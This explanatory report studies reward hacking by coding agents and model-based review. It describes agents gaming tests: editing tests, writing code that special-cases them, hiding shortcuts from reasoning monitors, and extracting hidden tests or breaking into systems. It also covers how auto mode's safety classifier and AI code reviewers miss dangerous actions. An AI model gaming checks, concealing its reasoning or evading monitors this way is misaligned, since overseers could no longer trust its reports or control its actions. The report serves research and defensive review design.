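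A coding agent can often see what grades its work, since it can run the project's tests. A model's behavior in conversation may therefore be poor evidence of how it will respond to a failing test.

### ImpossibleBench

Pass rates don't show how often agents take shortcuts, because honest solutions pass too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task descriptions. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, the tests require two different answers to the same question.

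The benchmark excludes SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests passed with the original fix or with no fix, leaving 349 tasks in each version. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, so any pass violated the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests included one wrong answer. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Shortcuts were much rarer on the shorter problems. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those whose tests included one wrong answer.

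Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' shortcuts on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, code that returned different results for the same input on successive calls, and values that counted as equal to whatever the test compared them with. A reviewer who only checks whether the agent changed the test files would miss all three of these methods.

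The experiment also varied the pressure to pass by allowing several submissions instead of one. Averaged over the models, this raised the pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the shortcut rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. The increase in the shortcut rate is modest, but it is what one would expect if optimisation causes part of the failure. Agents with one submission may also have been under some pressure already, since they could run the tests themselves before submitting.

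These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests are right and an honest solution usually exists. But they show that many agents pass a wrong test instead of following an instruction to stop.

### METR's evaluations

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents taking shortcuts on tasks they could solve honestly. The agents exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task setup to get impossibly high scores. Some changed the tests, and others found the answer that METR used to check their work. METR had tried the tasks on people and agents beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult.

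The models seemed to understand what users wanted. When METR asked about cheating strategies, the models disavowed them. In one comparison of prompts, which Rogero reproduces, they took shortcuts in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. The rate was 70% with a request not to "reward hack" and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. These differences may be due to chance, but no prompt brought the rate close to zero.

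### Whether the rates have fallen

Rates measured in 2026 run from zero to about 80%, depending on the model and the test:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, according to Rogero. It mostly tried to get the grading material out of the testing software.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.
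- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.
- The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

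Cursor's figure matters less for code review than the other figures do. An agent that copies the original fix gets an undeserved score, but its code is probably right. Also, when a company has a new bug, there is no published fix for an agent to copy.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models probably take fewer shortcuts than their predecessors. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. But these were different tests, so they don't measure how far the rate fell.

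Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on how it tested a model) compares the model more directly with the earlier Opus 4.6. According to the online notes *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview took shortcuts on impossible coding problems in 37.5% of cases, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates were 20% and 37.5%. All four rates could come from only 40 trials each. If so, the models differed by three trials without the prompt and seven with it.

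Low rates in tests may not carry over to real work. OpenAI's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Rogero notes that some models that took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks took them on harder versions. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models take more shortcuts.

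Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a shortcut rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to take shortcuts many times a day (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Suppose each of the billing company's ten daily runs offers one opportunity. The agent would take a shortcut about once every 12 or 13 working days at a rate of 0.8%, twice a week at 4.1%, and six times a day at 62.8%. Ordinary runs may offer fewer opportunities, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to include them.

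Transluce, a research lab, studied recorded coding sessions rather than evaluations. According to Rogero, it searched for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of sessions severe. This category is broader than gaming tests, but the result shows that the problem isn't confined to evaluations.

### Learned shortcuts, improvised shortcuts and honest mistakes

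Code that passes the tests without doing the task can have several causes, and not all of them match the 2016 mechanism.

The closest match is a shortcut that a model learned in training. It meets all three conditions for a recurrence because developers can't thoroughly review every attempt, tests decide the reward, and training optimises against those tests. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after training, as Anthropic did in its experiment with the 80 environments.

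An agent may also find a shortcut while working on a single task, after its honest attempts have failed. This meets the conditions too, because the agent has been revising its code based on test results, even though the model itself has not changed. Such a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from a learned habit, since an agent that edits a failing test on its tenth try may be doing what earlier training rewarded. Only the model's developer can correct a learned habit, but a company that uses the agent can remove some of the opportunities for shortcuts.

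An honest mistake that happens to pass the tests doesn't fit the mechanism. The agents that left the text conversion out of the Django patches may not have thought of a numeric password. But such mistakes do fit if a team retries until the tests pass, because retrying selects for mistakes that pass.

A reviewer often can't tell from the code whether an agent gamed the tests or misunderstood the task. In one ImpossibleBench task, the agent had to make Django use the new names of two database settings instead of the old ones, but the altered test required the old name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't determine whether it had made up the justification to pass the test or misunderstood the task.

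A reviewer who can read the agent's reasoning could tell many deliberate shortcuts from mistakes, as long as models keep writing their reasoning down. In 72% of the reward hacking episodes that Thaman studied, the model explained the shortcut in its reasoning, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes what can happen when training acts on the reasoning as well. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

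| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

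The use of suspicious words fell by 61%, but the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell much less. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the associated features did, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who relied on a count of suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

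Written reasoning is a proxy, as tests are, and it failed in the same way. People use it to judge how the model arrived at its code because they can't investigate every solution. Once training penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, the model could score better either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. It took more shortcuts and mentioned fewer of them, so its score improved but its behaviour did not.

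One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Rogero cites a similar result from OpenAI researchers. They found in 2025 that models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep hacking when training penalises what a monitor finds in that reasoning. In a report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

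### How far better tests and instructions help

There is good evidence that clearer instructions, tests that agents can't change, and extra checks that agents never see each help, so one could argue that these failures are faults in the setup that developers can fix.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced shortcuts on ImpossibleBench's shorter problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92% of cases under one of the looser prompts, but in only 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Stricter instructions helped much less on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

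Letting agents end a run by submitting a request for human help worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Hiding the tests brought shortcuts close to zero. This follows almost directly from the design, since an agent that can't see a wrong expected answer will rarely produce it. Hiding the tests also reduced performance on the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored that performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a test.

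Held-out tests are less useful for establishing that an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they added very little to what a model could detect by reading the solutions. But a team deciding whether to merge can still reject special-cased code that fails a held-out test, whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

Agents may also try to get past the new barriers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. When the Qwen team blocked some ways of fetching solutions from GitHub, agents tried other commands. According to Rogero, the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were apparently looking for a way to cheat on their assigned tests.

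Better test design can still remove many of the easy ways to pass without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws from past incidents and presents a tool that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them. Developers could check training tasks in a similar way before using them.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, training with prompts that strongly warned against reward hacking led to more sabotage and deception, while training with prompts that permitted it led to much less. One explanation is that when training rewards a forbidden shortcut, the model also learns to disobey. Permitting the shortcut avoids teaching disobedience but doesn't remove the shortcut, so developers still have to fix the tests.

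For a company that uses agents, letting them stop and ask for help may be the most practical of these measures, but it takes reviewers' time. Each time the billing agent reports a test that contradicts its task, an engineer has to work out which of the two is wrong.

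## Models as reviewers

Another model can take over some of the reviewing. It can judge every action and read every diff, and its performance doesn't seem to decline over long sessions. In the experiment with the planted command, Anthropic's classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands regardless of session length.

Amodei and colleagues suggested an early version of this idea in 2016. They proposed training a model on the few episodes that people had evaluated, then using it to predict the reward for the rest. The agent would give these predictions less weight than real evaluations. Today's model reviewers also predict what a careful person would decide, but they mostly rely on general training and written instructions rather than a team's past verdicts. In auto mode, their predictions count as much as a person's answer.

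### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier model to review actions, but most actions never reach it. Auto mode allows file reads and searches without review because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project because people can check them later. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the launch of further agents. A user's narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow the agent to run any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

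Allowing the edits leaves the checking to diff review, which many changes never get. There may also be more diffs to review. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests, although the most active users may have been the first to adopt it.

The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. This avoids the delay and expense of reasoning about every action.

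Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, for example by writing that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier. It left out the results because they can contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier missed more actions that went too far. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In AISI's simulation, a monitoring model also missed more violations when it could read the agent's reasoning.

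In the billing case, the classifier would probably block the log file upload even without information that the file contains a payment key. The default rules forbid sending data to a service the user never specified, and the command shows the file's destination.

The missing context causes some errors. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it. The classifier can evaluate a script the agent wrote, because the commands that created it are in view, but it presumably can't evaluate a malicious package the agent only downloaded.

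When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually adds one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

### A lower false-alarm rate and a higher miss rate

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
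|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 cases came from real sessions at Anthropic.

Reasoning reduces false alarms and increases misses, because it can only release actions that the fast answer would have blocked. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 50 of them are dangerous, the rate of 0.5% assumed earlier. The fast answer alone would block about 850 safe actions and miss three dangerous ones. With reasoning, the classifier would block about 40 safe actions and miss eight or nine dangerous ones. That may be a reasonable trade, since people who face a needless block every dozen actions would probably turn the classifier off.

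In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% figure is rough because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. How Anthropic collected the cases may matter more. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to detect, the true miss rate is higher.

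Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. This lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed.

A separate test of hostile instructions provides less evidence about how well the classifier works. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded even with almost all safeguards off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

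Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement over running without any approvals, but arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully. The testers in the planted-command experiment were far less careful than that. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

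### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's best evidence from real work comes from comparing flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A grading model scored the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, was harm that scored 7 or more out of 10. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

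Selection could explain the entire difference. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Auto mode lets agents work longer without a person, so the systems could well flag more of its sessions. People may also prefer manual approval for risky work.

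Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. About half of users had saved allow-rules for shell commands, and auto mode ignores the broadest ones. If this explains much of the gap, auto mode prevents harm by reviewing commands that would otherwise run unreviewed. The gap then wouldn't show that the classifier judges better than a person who reads the prompt.

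Errors by the grading model are a less likely explanation, because errors that affect both modes equally would obscure a difference rather than create one. If the grader mislabeled 2% of harmless sessions in each mode as seriously harmful, the true rates of serious harm would be about 4.4% and 0.4%.

Grading would favour auto mode only if the grader missed more harm there. That could happen if the grader makes the same mistakes as the classifier. In auto mode, a reviewed action runs only if the classifier accepts it, and a similar model grading the session may accept the same harmful actions. People could test this by grading a sample of sessions from each mode. Anthropic could address selection bias by randomly assigning the mode to users who agree to take part.

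### Catching wrong patches

Models also review finished code. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models on 90 Django patches written by agents. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed stronger tests. Each model had the problem report, the code and tools to run it, and had to accept or reject each patch. It reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

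| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high) | Right patches rejected (low / medium / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

Even the best setting caught only 30 of the 55 wrong patches. If 100 patches passed their tests and 17 of them were wrong, which is about the rate for Django, Opus 5.5 at medium effort would reject nine of the wrong patches and five of the right ones. Of the 86 it accepted, eight would be wrong, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 17% to 9%. That's useful at about ten cents a review, but it isn't enough to replace a careful reader.

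The stronger tests may make the reviewers look worse than they are by failing patches over behaviour that the problem report did not require. Opus 5.5 judged that the report required the tested behaviour for only six of the wrong patches and did not require it for 32. As a reviewer at medium effort, Opus 5.5 accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and the same model was both judge and reviewer.

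Reviewers also found some defects and accepted the patch anyway. Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches, and its comments described the defect in 12 of them. An engineer who read only the rejections and the reasons for them would have learned of the defect in 21 of the 55 wrong patches. Reading the comments on accepted patches as well would have raised this to 33.

Low effort produced something like rubber-stamping. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus 5.5 did no reasoning, and it accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct, so the low false-alarm rate comes partly from not checking.

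Two of the three researchers are connected with a tool that uses model reviewers, which makes the unflattering result somewhat more convincing. But the study covers only one project and one family of models. The patches are also for old public bugs, and Opus 5.5 could reproduce many of the original fixes from memory. This didn't seem to help, since it accepted wrong patches more often when it remembered the whole fix. That may be because a patch that resembled the fix looked right.

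### Finding problems in a pull request

GitHub's ReviewBench, released in October 2026, tests whether a reviewer can find problems rather than give a verdict. It uses 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories (Help Net Security, *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, 2026). It measures how many known issues a reviewer finds and how many of its findings are valid. GitHub collected the known issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. A model judges whether findings outside this list are valid.

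The best single-model setup found 61.3% of critical bugs on a budget of $3 a review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). GitHub estimates that, in use, the middle of Copilot's three review levels catches 61% of issues and that 75% of its comments point to real ones. The most thorough level catches an estimated 67% but costs $7.90 a review, compared with $1.18 for the middle level.

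The 6% false-alarm rate for Opus 5.5 is a share of correct patches, so it can't be compared directly with the quarter of comments that were wrong. A closer comparison is the share of rejections that are mistaken, which in the example with 100 patches would be five of 14, or about a third.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) found much lower detection rates. The strongest review agents it tested found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. These defects are probably harder to find than most, because they come from bug reports about code the projects had already accepted, so people had presumably missed them. ReviewBench's list, by contrast, includes issues that AI models originally found. Finding a third of the defects that people missed would be a worthwhile addition to human review, but it would be a poor result for a reviewer working alone.

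### Bugs that only an expert would recognise

Some wrong code looks right unless the reviewer knows a rule from outside the program. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and had models review them without a specification. Claude found ordinary bugs, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages, in all 25 reviews. It never found the bug in a function that estimated interest rates by a method bond markets don't use. In all five reviews, it raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

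Zietsman then had four AI tools review five functions that broke specialist rules, with each tool reviewing each function five times. The tools found the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. One medical function allowed the cause of an injury, such as a fall, as a patient's main diagnosis, and none of its 20 reviews caught this. Another function had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in every review that the swapped values were the official ones.

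Zietsman chose the bugs to test this weakness, so the 57% isn't an estimate for ordinary code. The experiments also included no correct functions, so a tool that flagged every function could have scored well. But the public rules in the experiment are an easier case than a company's private rules, which a model can't have learned in training.

Writing the rules down helps the reviewer. In one early run, the functions' descriptions accidentally stated the rule, which gave the reviewer something to compare the code with. The billing company could deliberately tell the reviewer that the payment provider retries failed requests, if someone at the company knows this.

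### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the other one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have the same blind spots, both may miss the full 20%. In general, if their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

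For two reviewers who each miss 20%, this comes to 4% plus ρ times 16%.

Shen and colleagues report enough detail to estimate ρ for one pair of models. Opus 5.5 at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku 5.5 at high effort missed 28. If the misses had been independent, the two models would have shared about 13 of them. They shared 21, which gives a correlation of about 0.57. With that correlation, if two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong patches, about 13% would get past both, more than three times the 4% expected from independent reviewers. The true correlation may be lower, because some of the patches labelled wrong may be fine, and both models would then be right to accept them.

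Asking the same model for a second review may help even less. When Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it reached the same verdict as before on every one. But GitHub has found that separate runs of one model can spot different bugs. The two findings are compatible, because a model can list different problems each time and still reach the same decision.

Models from different companies should share fewer blind spots. In ReviewBench, combining OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with Claude Opus 5.5 modestly raised the share of critical bugs found, from 61.3% to 66.2% on the same budget, but the pair still missed about a third of them. In Zietsman's experiments, Google's Gemini noticed the swapped fuel reserves every time, while the other three tools never did. The panel didn't help with the medical rule, which none of the models seemed to know.

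In GitHub's command-line agent, a GPT model can criticise a Claude model's plans, code and tests. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that adding the GPT reviewer to Claude Sonnet closed about three-quarters of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on a coding benchmark. In one case, the reviewer found that three files still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote, the kind of defect that is hard to see in a diff. But the result was compared only with Sonnet and Opus working alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model family and how much would have come from any second review.

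Extra reviewers also raise extra false alarms. Copilot's cheapest level runs four reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it. Suppose each of four independent reviewers has a 50% chance of finding a given bug and a 10% chance of raising a given false alarm. If one report is enough, the user hears about the bug 94% of the time and gets the false alarm 34% of the time. If two reviewers must agree, these rates fall to 69% and 5%. Voting tends to discard unusual findings that only one reviewer made, and those findings are the main reason for having different reviewers.

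### Who checks the reviewer

Often another model checks the findings of model reviewers. In Copilot's two more expensive levels, this additional model can also look at files outside the change. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled that situation, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. Checks like this remove false alarms but don't find bugs that no reviewer reported. They can also repeat the reviewers' mistakes, so somebody eventually has to compare the verdicts with careful human judgement or with what happened after the merge.

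False alarms are relatively easy to find, because an engineer sees the rejection and can object. Misses are harder to find because they look the same as correct approvals. At the error rates from March 2026, with 0.5% of actions dangerous, only about one in 1,200 of the actions that auto mode allows would be dangerous. Someone checking allowed actions at random would have to check about 10,000 to find as many misses as Anthropic's set of 52 contained. Random checks find wrong patches much more easily. In the example with 100 patches, one in 11 of those that Opus 5.5 accepts is wrong, so a team could learn a lot by carefully reviewing a few dozen accepted patches.

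Measuring a model reviewer by what people do afterwards can overstate how many problems it catches. GitHub estimates how many problems Copilot catches in actual use from how much human review is still needed. Help Net Security reports that detection, measured this way, rose 13.6% in a trial of a new version. The new version may well be better, but the measure would also rise if people came to trust Copilot and commented less, even if it caught no more bugs. Scores on ReviewBench rose too, which makes a real improvement more likely.

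### When a model's approval counts

In May 2026, GitHub advised teams to use automated review as a filter before human review, not as a replacement for it, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). If the model is only a filter, a problem it misses does limited damage because a person still has to approve the change, although that person may read less carefully if the model found nothing. If the model's approval satisfies the rule that someone other than the author must approve, a problem it misses can go straight into the shared code.

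Such a rule normally assumes that the second reviewer has separate knowledge and can answer for the decision. Two accounts that run the same model formally meet the rule but may share most of their blind spots. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot has been able since August 2026 to automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. As comments, these reviews add a check where there might otherwise be none. If a team counted them as approvals, one product could both write a change and approve it. At Bashi AI, agents approved changes through the lead's account, so model approvals already counted even though the rule did not provide for them.

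A model that approves code may also be open to persuasion. An agent usually writes the description of its own pull request, and a reviewer may rely on it to learn what the change is for. Auto mode's classifier isn't given text like this, and Shen and colleagues withheld it from their reviewers, so neither set of miss rates measures the effect of a persuasive description. A team could reduce the risk by giving the reviewer the person's original request instead of the agent's description.

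The larger risk is letting an agent revise its code until the reviewer approves. Suppose an agent works on hard bugs, and only one in ten of its attempts that pass the tests is correct. A reviewer with the error rates of Opus 5.5 at medium effort would approve 94% of the correct attempts and 47% of the incorrect ones, or 52% overall. After up to three independent attempts, 89% of the bugs would have an approved fix, and about four out of five of those fixes would be incorrect.

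This meets the three conditions for the failure predicted in 2016. Thorough review is scarce, the model's approval replaces it, and the agent keeps trying until it gets that approval. Limiting attempts would help, as in auto mode, where a person takes over after three blocks in a row. Three may be too many for code, because in this example just over half of the bugs would have an approved fix after one attempt, and most of those fixes would be wrong.

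## Choosing what people should review

If an engineer has time to review only two of the billing company's ten daily diffs, someone has to choose which ones. Two of the 2016 remedies for training can also guide how a team uses a fixed number of review hours. One lets the agent request evaluations, and the other has people judge only the top level of the work. In training, the best case to ask about is the one that teaches the agent most, but at a merge gate it's the one where a review is likely to prevent the most harm.

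### Random audits

The simplest policy is to choose at random. Suppose a team gives each merge a 10% chance of review, the reviewer never misses anything, and ten of the merges are bad. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

But each bad merge still has a 90% chance of getting through, and on average nine of the ten do.

Real reviewers miss things. If the team reviews a fraction f of merges and the reviewer catches a fraction d of the bad ones, the chance of catching at least one of k bad merges is

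1 − (1 − f × d)^k.

If reviewers catch half of the bad merges they review (d = 50%), which is close to what Kemerer and Paulk found for slow reviews, the chance of catching at least one of the ten bad merges falls to 40%, and each one has a 95% chance of getting through.

Random audits are much better for measuring how often things go wrong. Over 100 working days, the billing company merges 1,000 changes. Auditing 100 of them at three hours each takes three hours a day. If 10% of the merges are bad, a perfect reviewer would find about ten, and the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 6% to 17%. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of audits, so 100 audits of 10,000 merges would give nearly the same interval, even though each bad merge would have a 99% chance of going unaudited.

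If 10% of merges are bad, a reviewer who catches only half of them would report a failure rate of 5%. The company can correct for this if it has measured the reviewer's miss rate, for example by planting faults. Even if a perfect reviewer audits 100 merges and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be 3%, or 30 bad merges in 1,000. And if one of the 1,000 merges would wipe the customer records, there is a 90% chance that it isn't among the 100 audited.

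### Harm prevented per minute

To guard against a single disaster, a team has to look where disasters are likely. The value of a minute of review is roughly

p × h × d / t,

where p is the chance that the change or action is bad, h is the harm if it is, d is the chance that a review catches the problem in time, and t is the length of the review in minutes. Here are some invented figures for one day at the billing company:

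| Item | Chance it is bad | Harm if bad | Chance review catches it | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of a log file | 5% | $100,000 | 80% | 5 | $800 |
| Change to the database layout | 5% | $200,000 | 60% | 30 | $200 |
| Fix for the double charges | 20% | $50,000 | 50% | 180 | $28 |
| New wording on the invoice page | 10% | $200 | 90% | 10 | $1.80 |
| Reorganisation of old reporting code | 15% | $2,000 | 40% | 120 | $1 |

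An engineer with four hours could review the first four items. One who started with the longest diffs would spend those hours on the double-charge fix and half of the reorganisation, and never reach the upload. The layout change and the double-charge fix have the same expected harm ($10,000), but reviewing the layout change prevents about seven times as much harm per minute.

Nobody knows p or h precisely, but the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 800, so rough guesses are often enough. The formula also treats each review as all or nothing, but the half hour on the payment logic probably prevents more harm than the half hour on the last few files.

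Many developers already ration their attention in this way. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked about attention, 57% said they choose what to focus on within a pull request, 40% sort their queue by importance or by where they can add most, and 36% adjust their attention to the risk. Developers reported what they do and find helpful, but the survey didn't measure whether these practices help them catch more defects. Newman and colleagues warn that pointing reviewers to particular places may make them worse at finding defects elsewhere.

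### Predicting how much review a change will need

Two studies from 2026 tried to predict review effort from what is known when a pull request opens. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 33,707 agent pull requests from AIDev. It defined high-effort pull requests as the top 20% by number of reviews and comments, and predicted them from features such as the number of changed lines, file types and description length.

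On later pull requests, the model had an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked a random high-effort pull request above a random other one 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On repositories not in its training data, the AUC was 0.83. The 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort included 69% of the high-effort ones. Much of the accuracy on later pull requests came from size, which alone gave an AUC of 0.93, but on new repositories size alone gave only 0.65.

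In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many comments a pull request would get and how long it would take to merge. Their models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. The researchers attributed much of the rest to things that the pull request doesn't contain, such as whether a reviewer is free and how the team works. Their best model for predicting whether a pull request would be merged was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 91.8% for always guessing "merged".

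Both studies found that some changes were harder than they looked. Dao and colleagues' model missed small, safe-looking pull requests that stalled when a reviewer asked for something requiring judgement. Pansuriya and colleagues describe small, clearly written changes that reviewers later rejected for logic errors or missing tests.

A more serious problem is that these models learn from what reviewers did rather than what they should have done. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28% of the pull requests merged almost immediately. A dangerous change that someone merged within a minute counts as low-effort, so a team that followed the predictions would keep neglecting the same kinds of changes it neglects now. Predicted effort is a reasonable estimate of t, but it provides little information about p or h.

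### Predicting which changes will cause harm

In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) predicted harm more directly. They trained a model at Amazon's Prime Video on 149 changes that engineers had linked to incidents and 2,831 others. It found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of those it flagged were risky. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes were risky, the model would flag about 43, including 39 of the risky ones. A random choice of 43 would include about two risky changes.

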